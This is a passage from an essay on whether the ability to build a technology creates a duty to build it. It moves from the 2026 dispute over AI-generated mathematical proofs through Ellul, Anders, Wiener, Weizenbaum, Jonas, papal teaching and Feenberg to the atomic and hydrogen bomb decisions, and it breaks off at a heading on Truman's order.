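On 8 September OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which mathematicians regard as the hardest in the subject. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that companies were racing to solve famous problems to show what their models could do. On 11 September Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that this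 use of problems as a benchmark was harming their subject. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding, and that people who forget this may turn the tool against the goal.

Solving a famous mathematical problem used to be an excellent proxy for understanding. People couldn't do it without new ideas, so a solution was a sure sign that somebody had understood something. Other mathematicians would then spend years giving talks about the ideas and simplifying them, until a student could learn them from a textbook. But the proxy depended on people solving the problems. If a machine produces a proof that nobody has digested, the solution is no longer evidence that anyone understands more than before, even if the proof is entirely correct.

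Trying to solve a problem can also teach people a lot when they fail. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives an example from the childhood of Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal. At about 11, Gowers first heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive whole numbers raised to the same power, if that power is greater than two, never add up to another whole number raised to that power. Gowers tried to prove it for cubes by studying the gaps between them. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those gaps are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are 6 and 6. Gowers discovered that for *n*th powers, the gaps eventually settle at *n*!, which is 1 × 2 × ... × *n*. This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it made the mathematics Gowers learned later much easier to understand. Someone who simply looked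 up a proof would have had the answer without learning any of this.

On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger collection. The Chinese journalist Lü Qian (2026) reports in *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* that an internal model had tried about 4,000 problems and that the company published material on 372 sets of results. Some of the proofs came with code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but people still have to work out what the result means, what is new in it and whose earlier work it uses. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, read the paper on that problem at once. She complained of vague steps, puzzling references and constructions that were hard to understand.

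The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), which mathematicians had founded the month before, called the release of over 700 files "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. On 29 September, an advisory group on mathematics and AI had recommended that companies not test advanced problems on internal models or use mathematical results as marketing. OpenAI said it had taken the group's advice into account, but the AHM replied that OpenAI had ignored the main point. Ten days after the release, OpenAI pledged $5m to a mathematics foundation, as Euronews reports in *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

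The companies may not have displaced any goal, since a company can displace the goal of understanding mathematics only if it once had that goal. The mathematician M. Levent Doğan makes this point in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published on a website about AI and mathematics. Doğan asks what one can say to the claim that companies have different aims from mathematicians except "Well, of course". If a company solves problems to show investors or customers what its model can do, the solutions are a means to that end, and they serve it well. Mathematicians may have good reason to object to how this affects them, but the company hasn't mistaken a means for an end.

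Doğan and others think that goal displacement is easier to see in mathematics itself. Universities judge young mathematicians by their lists of publications, and departments count papers and citations. Doğan argues that mathematicians, who have rewarded output for decades, can hardly blame machines for producing a lot of it. The declaration says that the profession's most precious resources are its students and ideas, and that mathematicians nurture both with great care. *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026) replies with a list of people the profession neglected, several of whom did work that bears on the Navier–Stokes problem. Antisemitism kept one of them, Juliusz Schauder, out of university posts in Poland, and he asked mathematicians abroad for help before the Germans murdered him. These replies accuse mathematicians of not living up to the goal that the declaration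 sets out for mathematics, which doesn't show that the declaration is wrong about the goal and if anything assumes that it is right.

### When it is reasonable to value a means

Gowers refused to sign for a different reason. He didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that they had the wrong temperament. He thinks some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and see understanding as an important means to that, while others want above all to understand and see problems as the means. Most fall somewhere in between, and he thinks having the whole range has been good for mathematics.

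This is a serious objection to the declaration's wording, and to any theory that gives each activity a single proper end that anyone can identify. It is less useful as a defence of the companies, because a mathematician who loves solving problems doesn't obviously gain when a machine solves them first, any more than a keen climber gains from a cable car to the summit.

In the same Proofs and Prompts article, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind (no relation to C. Thi Nguyen), calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and thinks that truths have value even if nobody can explain them. He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, as mathematicians accepted symbolic algebra, then computer-assisted proofs, then proofs too long for any one person to absorb. Mathematicians also routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand.

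If knowledge is an end in itself, somebody who pursues it for its own sake hasn't confused a means with an end. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks all research needs a practical purpose. But it matters what we count as knowledge. If a machine produces a proof that nobody has read, it has established that a theorem is true, but it would be odd to say that mathematicians now know why. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that even people who want only answers need understanding to work out which questions to ask. So understanding would be worth protecting even if it were merely a means.

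There is nothing inherently wrong with coming to value a means for its own sake. Mill used the miser to make this point about virtue. He thought people first value honesty and kindness because these lead to pleasure or prevent pain, and then, through association, come to care about being good for its own sake. He judged such new ends by their effects, and he welcomed this one because a love of virtue makes people useful to others, whereas a love of money can make them harmful.

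A gardener who began growing vegetables to save money, and now grows them at a loss for enjoyment, has changed goals without making a mistake. The trouble comes when people keep giving the old end as their reason while acting against it. Someone who takes up walking for their health, and then walks on an injured knee to reach 10,000 steps, would still say they were doing it for their health, even though they are damaging it.

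An organisation has less freedom than the gardener to change its goals, because other people pay for its work or live with its risks. Suppose a laboratory raises money to cure diseases and gradually becomes more interested in building the largest machine it can. Its staff may sincerely approve of the new goal, but its funders and neighbours agreed to the old one. The companies building powerful AI have also stated their purposes, and outsiders can hold them to those.

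Hofmann's more basic worry is that talk of means becoming ends gives people an excuse. Winner wrote of large technical systems that "the artificial slave gradually subverts the rule of its master". If that were literally true, nobody could blame the master, since "ought" implies "can" and the master could do nothing. But people develop, sell, buy and use every technology, and Hofmann can't see how a technology could remove their responsibility for making it. He thinks belief in a technological imperative partly brings about what it describes, because people who think they have no choice stop assessing what they build.

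Hofmann doesn't conclude that technology is neutral. A respirator can only keep someone breathing, so people who build respirators treat that as worthwhile. A doctor who has one beside a dying child may not be free to leave it switched off. Ultrasound, by contrast, has many uses. In the debate over screening pregnant women, some people argued that once doctors had the technology, nobody could stop parents from using it to select for sex or against minor defects. Hofmann answers that allowing ultrasound doesn't commit anyone to allowing every use of it. General-purpose AI models are more like ultrasound in this respect, so deciding to build one leaves most decisions about its use open.

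His charge is fair against anyone who says the technology made them do it. It is less fair against explanations based on habit, rules and scores, because those describe things people do and could do differently. Officials who know about Merton's argument have less excuse for applying a rule to a case like Balchen's, and a researcher who knows how citation counts can become the goal can decide not to look at them. Weil's rulers are the hardest case, because any one of them who stops may lose everything. None of them can end the race alone, but they are still responsible for whether they look for a way to end it together.

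## Warnings that power outgrows judgement

Simone Weil feared that people racing for power would never put it to good use. In the decades after Hiroshima, other critics feared that people already had more power than they could use wisely, whether or not they were racing. These critics all thought people moved too easily from "we can" to "we should", but they disagreed about how much anyone could do about it.

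### Efficiency in place of choice

Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English ten years later, covers methods as well as machines. Ellul uses "technique" for any method that people have rationally worked out to be as efficient as possible, whether in surgery, advertising or police work.

1. People compare methods by their efficiency, which they can measure.
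2. For any given task, one method turns out to be the most efficient.
3. Accepting that method is no more a choice than accepting that four is more than three.
4. Anyone who prefers an older or kinder method has to compete with people who use the efficient one, and will lose.
5. So people use each new technique as soon as it is available, whether it is good or evil.

Soustelle said in May 1960, three months after France's first nuclear test, that the atomic bomb was necessary because it was possible. Ellul called this a master phrase for all technical evolution, and he meant it as a criticism. He thought modern people mistake possibility for necessity, so that by the time they say they ought to use something, they have already accepted it. Ellul was attacking the claim that people ought to build whatever they can, but he came close to granting that they inevitably will.

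The weak point is step 2, because efficiency depends on what people choose to count, even if they choose carelessly. A coal plant may be the cheapest way to make electricity if people ignore the smoke, but one of the worst if they count it. Efficiency also only compares ways of doing the same task. An atomic bomb destroys a city very efficiently, but that is a reason to build one only if somebody wants to be able to destroy cities.

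Many critics have called Ellul a fatalist. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* admits that he can sound like one and attributes this partly to the early 1950s, when people remembered the world war and had just entered the atomic age. Ellul denied the charge in a foreword to the English edition, writing that he was describing what would happen if people gave up their responsibilities, and that things might change if enough of them saw the danger. That position is reasonable, but it is hard to find in steps 3 and 4, which are unconditional.

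Günther Anders, a German philosopher who spent years campaigning against nuclear weapons, made the same accusation more angrily. In *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, he wrote in 1979 that "the possible is generally accepted as the compulsory". He compared this attitude to a ban on abortion, under which any product that engineers could make is already "in gestation" and nobody may prevent its birth. Many of these products meet no need, he argued, so companies have to create the need by advertising. He joked that honest people would pray for their daily hunger instead of their daily bread, so that the bread factories could keep running. His grimmest example was an arsenal big enough to kill everyone many times over, because nobody could want to kill everyone more than once.

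Anders is describing how people think, and he attacks the duty claim by stating it so baldly that it looks mad. His description goes too far. Military planners wanted some of those surplus warheads so that enough would survive a surprise attack. That may have been a bad reason, but it was about a rival, not about what engineers could do. Anders also claimed that armies have used every weapon that anyone has produced. He dismissed poison gas as an exception, saying it proved unusable in 1918 only because it endangered the troops who released it. But an army that leaves a weapon unused for that reason is judging it by its consequences, which Anders said people no longer do.

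### Imagination, purpose and wisdom

Anders had a better argument, based on the mismatch between our different faculties, which he described as the theme of nearly all his essays. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* explains his "Promethean gap" as the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine. We feel responsible for effects that we can picture, and the larger an effect is, the less of it we can picture. Someone who could never strangle a child might therefore be able to drop a bomb on a city. If Anders is right, the people with the most power to do harm may feel the least responsible for it.

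This counts against the value claim, because it makes a new capability dangerous even when it works perfectly. Anders opposed the American space programme because its complete success suggested to him that other colossal projects, such as nuclear attacks from space platforms, might succeed as well.

However, people can judge a harm without picturing it. An epidemiologist can't imagine a million deaths any better than anyone else, but can count them and recommend a vaccine. Feelings are often the worse guide, since people will give more to save one child whose photograph they have seen than to save thousands they have only read about. Anders's argument then reduces to a worry about motivation, that a government might have all the right figures and still do nothing because they don't frighten anyone.

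Political Theology Network insists that Anders was not a determinist, since he always blamed the people who went along with technology, himself included. This is harder to believe given his own preface, where he calls the age of technology "definitive and irrevocable" and says that technology has become the subject of history while humans are merely "co-historical". His years of protest don't prove that he was hopeful either, because he wrote that he had joined the struggle against the Vietnam War out of duty, with little hope of success. Perhaps he thought that people could not undo the technological age but could still refuse particular things within it.

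Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), complained in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) that Americans admired "know-how" but had too little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. A human servant would know what the couple didn't want, but a machine may do exactly what we ask, and if it works faster than we can follow, it may finish before we notice that we asked for the wrong thing.

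For Wiener, a more powerful machine is better only if we know what to ask of it, which contradicts the value claim. He also rejected in practice the idea that scientists must hand over whatever they know. In 1947 he published a letter refusing to send an aircraft company's researcher a paper that would have helped with guided missiles.

A rule that purposes must come first would have stopped a good deal of useful invention, because people often discover what they want by building things. Nobody had a settled view of what telephones were for before they existed. But people can learn this way only when their mistakes are small enough to correct, so Wiener's warning applies best to machines whose first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

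Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the question through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, and Weizenbaum was shocked that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate their work. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. He thought a judge or therapist needs wisdom that comes from living a human life. A computer hasn't lived one, so at best it can produce the decisions without the understanding we owe to a person in trouble. He therefore rejected both the duty claim and the weaker idea that we may do whatever we can do.

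John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought it was a mistake even to ask this, but he can't dismiss the question when the alternative to a computer is a tired judge with four minutes for each case, or a therapist the patient can't afford. AI systems already act as therapists for some people, as Political Theology Network mentions, and a person with nobody else to talk to may reasonably prefer one to nothing. The understanding that people owe each other is one good among several, and refusing to automate can leave some people without help.

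Weizenbaum also objected to projects whose side effects are irreversible and not entirely foreseeable. He thought nobody should pursue one unless it met a pressing human need that nothing else could readily meet. This test has aged better than his remarks on judges because it doesn't depend on what computers lack.

### Jonas on power and care

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas built an ethics around irreversible effects. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human beings, who sail the winter sea, net fish and plough the Earth year after year, yet leave it "unwearied". Jonas thought all earlier ethics assumed that people couldn't do nature lasting harm and so weren't responsible for it. In his view, morality was about neighbours because most of what people did affected only those around them, in the near future. No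 one blamed a person whose well-meant and careful act did damage a century later.

Jonas argues that modern technology has made these assumptions false. Its effects spread across the planet and into the distant future, and they accumulate and are often irreversible. Later generations then have to act in a situation nobody has faced before, so past experience is little help to them.

1. Human beings now have the power to ruin the conditions of human life, and much of the rest of living nature.
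2. Anyone with power over something that is both valuable and vulnerable is responsible for it.
3. Future human life and living nature are valuable, and they are now vulnerable to us.
4. We are therefore responsible for them, as far as our power extends.
5. Our power to act is greater than our power to foresee the results or to judge them.
6. Someone responsible for a thing that nobody could replace, who doesn't know what an act will do to it, ought to hold back.

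A babysitter has duties to a baby because they have almost unlimited power over it, but it doesn't follow that they ought to do everything they can to the baby. The University of Vienna's *Textblaetter Jonas*, a set of excerpts for students, contains Jonas's definition of responsibility, in which control over another's welfare includes an obligation for it. Moser's *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit* (2016) describes this as a reversal, because people once had to justify themselves to God, sovereigns and the law above them, whereas Jonas requires the powerful to justify themselves to the vulnerable.

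Jonas agrees that power brings duties, but he rejects the duty claim because what we owe depends on what the vulnerable need. Sometimes they need us to act. For example, a babysitter who does nothing for fear of causing harm is neglecting the baby.

The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3. Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* explains how Jonas defended them. He argued that every organism works to stay alive, so living things have purposes, and nature isn't the valueless machinery that materialists describe. In his view, a being that strives to exist ought to exist, and once its existence depends on us, we ought to preserve it. The clearest case is a newborn child, whose need creates an obligation its parents can't decline.

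But a tapeworm also strives to exist, and a doctor has no duty to preserve it. Jonas accepted that life has to feed on life, so he didn't think every organism has an absolute claim on us. Still, if striving is enough to give a being value, he needs some further reason to put the patient before the worm. The example of the newborn doesn't quite cover future generations either, since a newborn already exists and can be harmed. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a University of Georgia dissertation, concludes that Jonas's proof that humanity ought to exist is untenable, but also tries to overcome some of the difficulties.

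The practical argument works without the proof, because most people already believe that it would be terrible if human beings destroyed themselves and that we shouldn't leave our descendants a ruined planet. They can accept premise 3 without having a view about the purposes of other living things.

Jonas thought that Kant's ethics could not supply a duty to preserve humanity. Under Kant's test, I may act only in a way that I could will, without contradicting myself, for everyone to act. But there is no contradiction in wanting the present generation to enjoy itself and the human race then to end. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that the effects of our actions should be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it to governments more than to individuals, since hardly anyone can endanger humanity alone.

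Jonas offered several wordings of his imperative, and they are not equivalent. One requires only that we not compromise the conditions for humanity to continue indefinitely on Earth. Jonas discusses drugs and electrodes in the brain as a coming form of behaviour control. If a government used them to keep everyone alive and content for ever, humanity would continue, so this wording would allow it. The wording that mentions "genuine" human life would not, but then we have to say what makes a human life genuine, and people disagree about this much more than about extinction.

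Jonas thought technology had changed from a way of meeting limited needs into what many people see as the main business of mankind. Success brings prestige and money to the people who extend our powers, so other human abilities get less of both. "If nothing succeeds like success, nothing also entraps like success," he wrote. This is how he explains the value claim's appeal, and the process resembles the goal displacement that Merton and Simmel described.

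He conceded that we are "almost compelled to use" our new powers, and that once we have them, we use them. He thought this made ethics more necessary. People have a commandment against killing because killing happens, and nobody would forbid something that no one was inclined to do. A prediction that people will use a dangerous technology is therefore a poor argument against trying to restrain them.

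Jonas was much less sure who would impose the restraint. Elected governments answer to people who are alive now, and "the non-existent has no lobby". In his later book, he considered whether communist governments might do better, since in theory they could plan for the long term and impose sacrifices. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of that book in the Claremont Review of Books, he found that in practice they were as devoted to technology and economic gain as anyone else.

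### Giving priority to the bad forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984), Jonas argues that when experts disagree about whether a new technology will bring great benefits or catastrophe, and nobody can show who is right, we should give priority to the bad forecast. Holding back from a beneficial technology usually only delays the improvement, while going ahead with a catastrophic one may leave us no future. In his firmest statement of the rule, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, he says we must never stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

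In the 1973 essay, Jonas wrote that fear works for dangers that might hit us but fails for distant ones, and he wondered whether anything except a sense of the sacred could replace it. In the book he gives a more practical answer, the "heuristics of fear". He wanted forecasters to make remote dangers vivid and the rest of us to train ourselves to fear them. This would help to close the gap Anders described between what we can make and what we can imagine.

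Jonas also defended forecasters against ridicule. A prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to laugh at the prophets when the doom doesn't arrive. That is fair to people whose warnings others acted on. Before 2000, for example, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only two digits of the year, and the lack of disasters afterwards doesn't show that the work was unnecessary. But no disaster would have followed a false alarm either, so we can judge a warning only by the reasons for it, and perhaps by what happened to people who ignored it.

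The rule also needs a limit on which forecasts count. A gloomy enough person could imagine almost any invention ending in the ruin of mankind. If every such forecast had priority, we could hardly do anything new, so a bad forecast has to describe a mechanism that informed people take seriously. Jonas therefore still has to judge how likely outcomes are, although he made the rule for situations in which we are bad at judging those likelihoods.

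This matters most when doing nothing is also dangerous. Imagine that astronomers find a comet with a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in thirty years and killing everyone. Engineers could build a device that would turn it away nine times out of ten, which would reduce the risk from the comet to 0.2%. But a device that can push a comet away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it, by accident or on purpose. The astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out this danger in the 1990s. Suppose it adds an independent risk of 0.5%.

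Extinction is the worst forecast both for building the device and for not building it. If the rule forbids any act or omission that might end humanity, it forbids both options, so it is as useless as "can implies ought" was when it required a company both to build a machine and not to build it. The obvious fix is to choose the option with the smaller chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 0.7% with the device and 2% without it, so we should build it. If the risk of misuse were 3% instead, the total risk with the device would be about 3.2%, and we should accept the risk from the comet rather than build it.

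In the excerpts from the University of Vienna, Jonas excludes the great gambles of technology because people undertake them for steady improvement or, at their most ambitious, for an earthly paradise, rather than to save what exists or to remedy what is unbearable. His reasoning might therefore not exclude a gamble to save what exists, such as the device. If so, his rule permits much more action than it first appears to.

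A frontier developer could invoke the same exception by arguing that superintelligence would protect humanity from a pandemic or a nuclear war. It would have to show that the threat endangers humanity as a whole, that no safer means would work, and that building superintelligence would remove more danger than it added. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody has figures for it like those invented for the comet. A developer who wanted to cure cancer would have a weaker case under Jonas's rule, since humanity has always lived with cancer and would survive it. Many patients would answer that "unbearable" describes their illness exactly. Jonas could reply that their suffering justifies large risks to those who accept them, but not a risk to everybody who will ever live.

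He had doubts even about the greatest possible medical success, an end to death. If people stopped dying, they would have to stop having children to keep the Earth from filling up, and the world would lose the people who see it for the first time. He didn't claim to know that this would be worse. He argued that nobody had ever had to choose how long human beings should live, and that being able to change it didn't help us decide what to choose.

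### The popes on power and progress

Romano Guardini, an Italian-born Catholic priest and philosopher who taught in Germany, argued in *The End of the Modern World* (1950) that modern people had gained power over things but not over their own power. He thought they had no training in how to use it and mistook every increase in power for progress.

Pope Francis quoted Guardini several times in *Laudato si'* (2015), an encyclical (a papal letter on the Church's teaching) about the environment, and attacked the value claim in much the same words. He added that nuclear energy, biotechnology and computing have given power to the people with the knowledge and, above all, the money to use them, rather than to humanity in general. It is useful to ask who holds the power whenever an argument begins "we can", because the people who can are often a small part of the "we" who will live with the result.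 Francis said that nobody was proposing a return to the Stone Age, but that we need to slow down.

Leo XIV applied this teaching to artificial intelligence in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, which dealt with the first industrial revolution (The Pillar, *Magnifica humanitas*). Leo XIV (2026) says technology can't be neutral, because its character comes from the people who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it", but he denies that it is "inherently evil" or a force hostile to humanity. The encyclical also discusses power and progress, a slower pace, and "disarming" AI.

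"Disarming" is apt because it classes AI with the weapons that rivals hold against each other. But rivals can rarely disarm one at a time, so an appeal to disarm is an adequate response to the pressure claim only if it reaches all of them together and each can check that the others have disarmed.

The idea that power has outgrown conscience is hard to test. In some fields conscience has grown a good deal. Doctors in 1900 could experiment on patients without asking them, and today they need consent, although medicine is far more powerful. Those rules took decades and some terrible scandals to arrive, which supports the popes' view that conscience lags behind but also shows that it can catch up. Slowing down would then be worthwhile if people used the extra time to work out the rules, but six more months of the same work would achieve very little.

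### Technology as a social choice

Leo XIV includes regulators among the people who give technology its character. Ellul would have thought this naive, but the American philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues in *Democratic Rationalization* that Ellul misunderstood technology. He says Ellul and Martin Heidegger confused technology in general with the particular technologies that the West developed in the last century, which left them hoping for a spiritual renewal too vague to guide any engineer.

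Feenberg's main premise is that engineers can usually solve a problem in several ways that all work, so efficiency doesn't settle which one people adopt. His example, the early bicycle, comes from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. One early design had a high front wheel, which made it fast but unstable and suited young men who wanted to race. Another had two wheels of equal size and suited people who wanted transport. The two designs were on the road together for years, and neither was a stage in the development of the other. The safer, equal-wheeled design won and then received all the later improvements, which made its victory look inevitable and the high-wheeler look like a clumsy ancestor of the modern bicycle.

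People can also change what a technology is for after they start using it. The French telephone company designed its Minitel terminal in the 1980s to give households access to databases. Many users preferred to chat anonymously with strangers, often in search of sex, and the service became largely a means of conversation.

This is good evidence against step 2 of Ellul's argument, but weaker evidence against the inevitability claim, because people built both kinds of bicycle. Society may be able to choose among designs without being able to choose to have none of them. Knowing that engineers could have designed nuclear weapons differently, for example, would do little to reassure people who live under the threat of them.

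Feenberg's other historical case bears on the claim about competitive pressure. In 1844 Parliament debated a bill to limit the working hours of women and children in factories. Lord Ashley wanted strict limits, but Sir James Graham replied that British manufacturers were in a "close race of competition" with foreigners and that such limits would be fatal. Factory owners believed that their machines, which they had built with children in mind, required small workers. Feenberg reports that none of these fears came true after the regulators won. Factories used labour more intensively, and children went to school and grew into skilled, disciplined adults, whom designers came to rely on.

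He makes it sound quicker than it was. The 1844 Act still let eight-year-olds work half days, and it took several more decades of legislation to get children out of the mills. But the prediction of ruin, a kind that people in a race tend to make, was wrong even though Britain restrained its industry without waiting for its competitors to agree.

But Parliament was regulating how people used machines, and could have repealed the law if trade had collapsed. A government that fears losing a war may not have the chance to reverse its decision. Feenberg's argument also leaves Jonas's worry in place, because a society that is free to choose its technologies can still choose badly. The telephone company could watch how its customers used the Minitel and adapt, but a society that builds a machine capable of ending human life might not be able to correct a mistake.

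## The atomic and hydrogen bombs as a test

Jacques Soustelle thought the atomic bomb was necessary because it was possible. If that is why governments build such weapons, we would expect them to learn that a weapon is possible before deciding to have it. But the United States decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, more than a year before anyone knew how to make one that would work. Many of the people involved also recorded their reasons, some at the time and others in sworn testimony a few years later, so we can compare those reasons with their actions.

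### Oppenheimer's speech at Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, designed and built the first atomic bombs. On 2 November 1945, shortly after resigning, he spoke to the laboratory's scientists about the reasons they had given for doing this work. *Farewell, Los Alamos* (Oppenheimer, 1945), the text of the speech, lists several. At first they feared that the enemy would get the bomb before them, though this fear faded once it was clear that the Allies would win. Some were curious and some wanted adventure. Others argued that since atomic weapons were possible in principle, the world should find out what they could do and deal with them, rather than live under the threat of weapons no one had yet built. Many also thought that the United States was the country least likely to turn the bomb into a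 disaster.

Oppenheimer believed all of this and thought he had said all of it himself at one time or another. But the real reason, he went on, was that the work was "an organic necessity", because a scientist "cannot stop such a thing". His argument seems to be this:

1. It is good to find out how the world works.
2. Knowledge of the world, and the power it gives, are valuable to humanity in themselves.
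3. So it is good to give mankind "the greatest possible power to control the world", to use according to its own values.
4. Nobody can be a scientist without believing these things.
5. So scientists who knew that an atomic bomb was possible could not have refused to build it.

Step 2 is the value claim in almost pure form, but someone can accept it without accepting step 5. A scientist can believe it is good to know how poisons work and still refuse to make one. Oppenheimer admitted in the same speech that the bomb contained no revolutionary ideas, and he didn't feel that anyone had "really learned, in a deep sense, very much" by making it. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission before the Los Alamos laboratory existed. A love of knowledge explains that discovery much better than it explains the two years of engineering at Los Alamos.

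The laboratory gave the bomb to one government rather than to mankind, and that government kept the methods secret. This troubled Oppenheimer, who pointed out that the United States had 140 million people and the world had two billion. His premises are a better argument for sharing the physicists' knowledge than for using it to build a weapon.

People who quote only the passage about power make him sound more reckless than he was. Later in the speech he proposed an interim agreement between nations, with a joint commission to develop atomic energy, exchanges of scientists and a rule "that no bombs be made". So he thought that people could know how to make a bomb, and value that knowledge, without making more, although he said scientists could not stop before they had made the first one.

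### The physicist who stopped

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944, was one of the scientists who stopped working on the bomb. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (Sherwin, 1989), he told the historian Martin Sherwin that he had thought of a bomb early in 1939 and had spent months looking for a justification for working on it. The only one he found was deterrence. If Hitler might get a bomb, he reasoned, somebody else had to have one first. He consulted his old professor in Poland, who wouldn't advise him but said he would not do such work himself. Rotblat put his doubts aside after Germany overran Poland.

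This justification depended entirely on Germany. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article Rotblat published forty years after leaving the Manhattan Project, describes a dinner in March 1944 with General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was appalled, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. But he stayed until late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He then asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

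Historians have only Rotblat's later recollections for much of this. He told Sherwin that the news about Germany reached him in October. Sherwin doubted the date, because American investigators found direct evidence only later, but Rotblat was certain. A notice of his death in The New York Review of Books, by someone who had exchanged emails with him, also attributes his departure to this news rather than the general's remark. Brown's (2025) biography, *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, is more cautious, calling the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's article suggests, "but no less noble".

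Rotblat also wondered why other scientists who had joined because of Germany did not leave. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. According to Rotblat, the scientists in these groups had a social conscience but were a minority, and most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

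Scientists who stayed to save lives in the war with Japan had a new purpose, whether or not it justified the bomb, so they were still building a means to an end. The curious scientists come closest to the technological imperative, because they wanted to finish the bomb to see it work. However, security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving once he had decided to go, so his ranking of his colleagues' motives relies on earlier and much later conversations and can only be a rough impression.

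His departure shows that "cannot stop" was untrue of at least one good physicist. It probably had little effect on the bomb's development, since the laboratory had many other good physicists.

### The advisers' report of October 1949

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join together and release energy. Physicists at Los Alamos called it "the Super". They had discussed it since 1942 without finding a design they trusted, and officials in Washington had shown little urgency about it. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, called for "a quantum jump" to stay ahead. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence were soon promoting the Super in Washington too.

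On 21 October Oppenheimer, who now chaired the Commission's General Advisory Committee, wrote about this to James Conant, a fellow member and the president of Harvard. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edition of the transcript of a later hearing, includes the letter. Oppenheimer told Conant that technically the Super was "not very different" from what it had been seven years earlier, and that he wasn't sure "the miserable thing" would work. But the climate of opinion had changed. He thought it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, but he worried that congressmen and generals had come to see it as the answer to the Soviet advance.

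Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They were not pacifists, and in their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) they asked the Commission to look into producing more material for atomic bombs and to do more to make such bombs usable on the battlefield. They gave a determined effort on the Super a "better than even chance" of producing a weapon within five years. They estimated that the weapon would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and would devastate hundreds of square miles. Once the designers solved the problem of igniting the fuel, they could make the weapon as large as they liked by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen.

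They also wrote that nobody could explore the Super "without developing it and proof-firing it". Neither calculations nor any experiment short of a full test would show whether a design worked. This ruled out the compromise Oppenheimer's speech had suggested, which was to gain the knowledge without building the bombs.

All eight hoped the world could avoid these weapons, and thought it would be wrong "at the present moment" to make an all-out effort. They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex stating that "a super bomb should never be produced". They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide", and thought the danger to mankind far outweighed any military advantage. They acknowledged the argument that the Russians might build one, but replied that an American Super wouldn't deter them from trying, and that the existing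 stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. They hoped American restraint would set an example.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi signed a separate, more strongly worded annex that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon, and pointed out that it could probably detect any test that broke the pledge. Fermi later testified that if the attempt to outlaw the weapon had failed, he thought the country should "with considerable regret go ahead", so he was readier to build it than colleagues who had used milder words. His position was consistent. He rejected the value claim because he thought the weapon had no value in itself, but accepted the pressure claim because he thought a rival might leave his country with no acceptable alternative.

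### Truman's order

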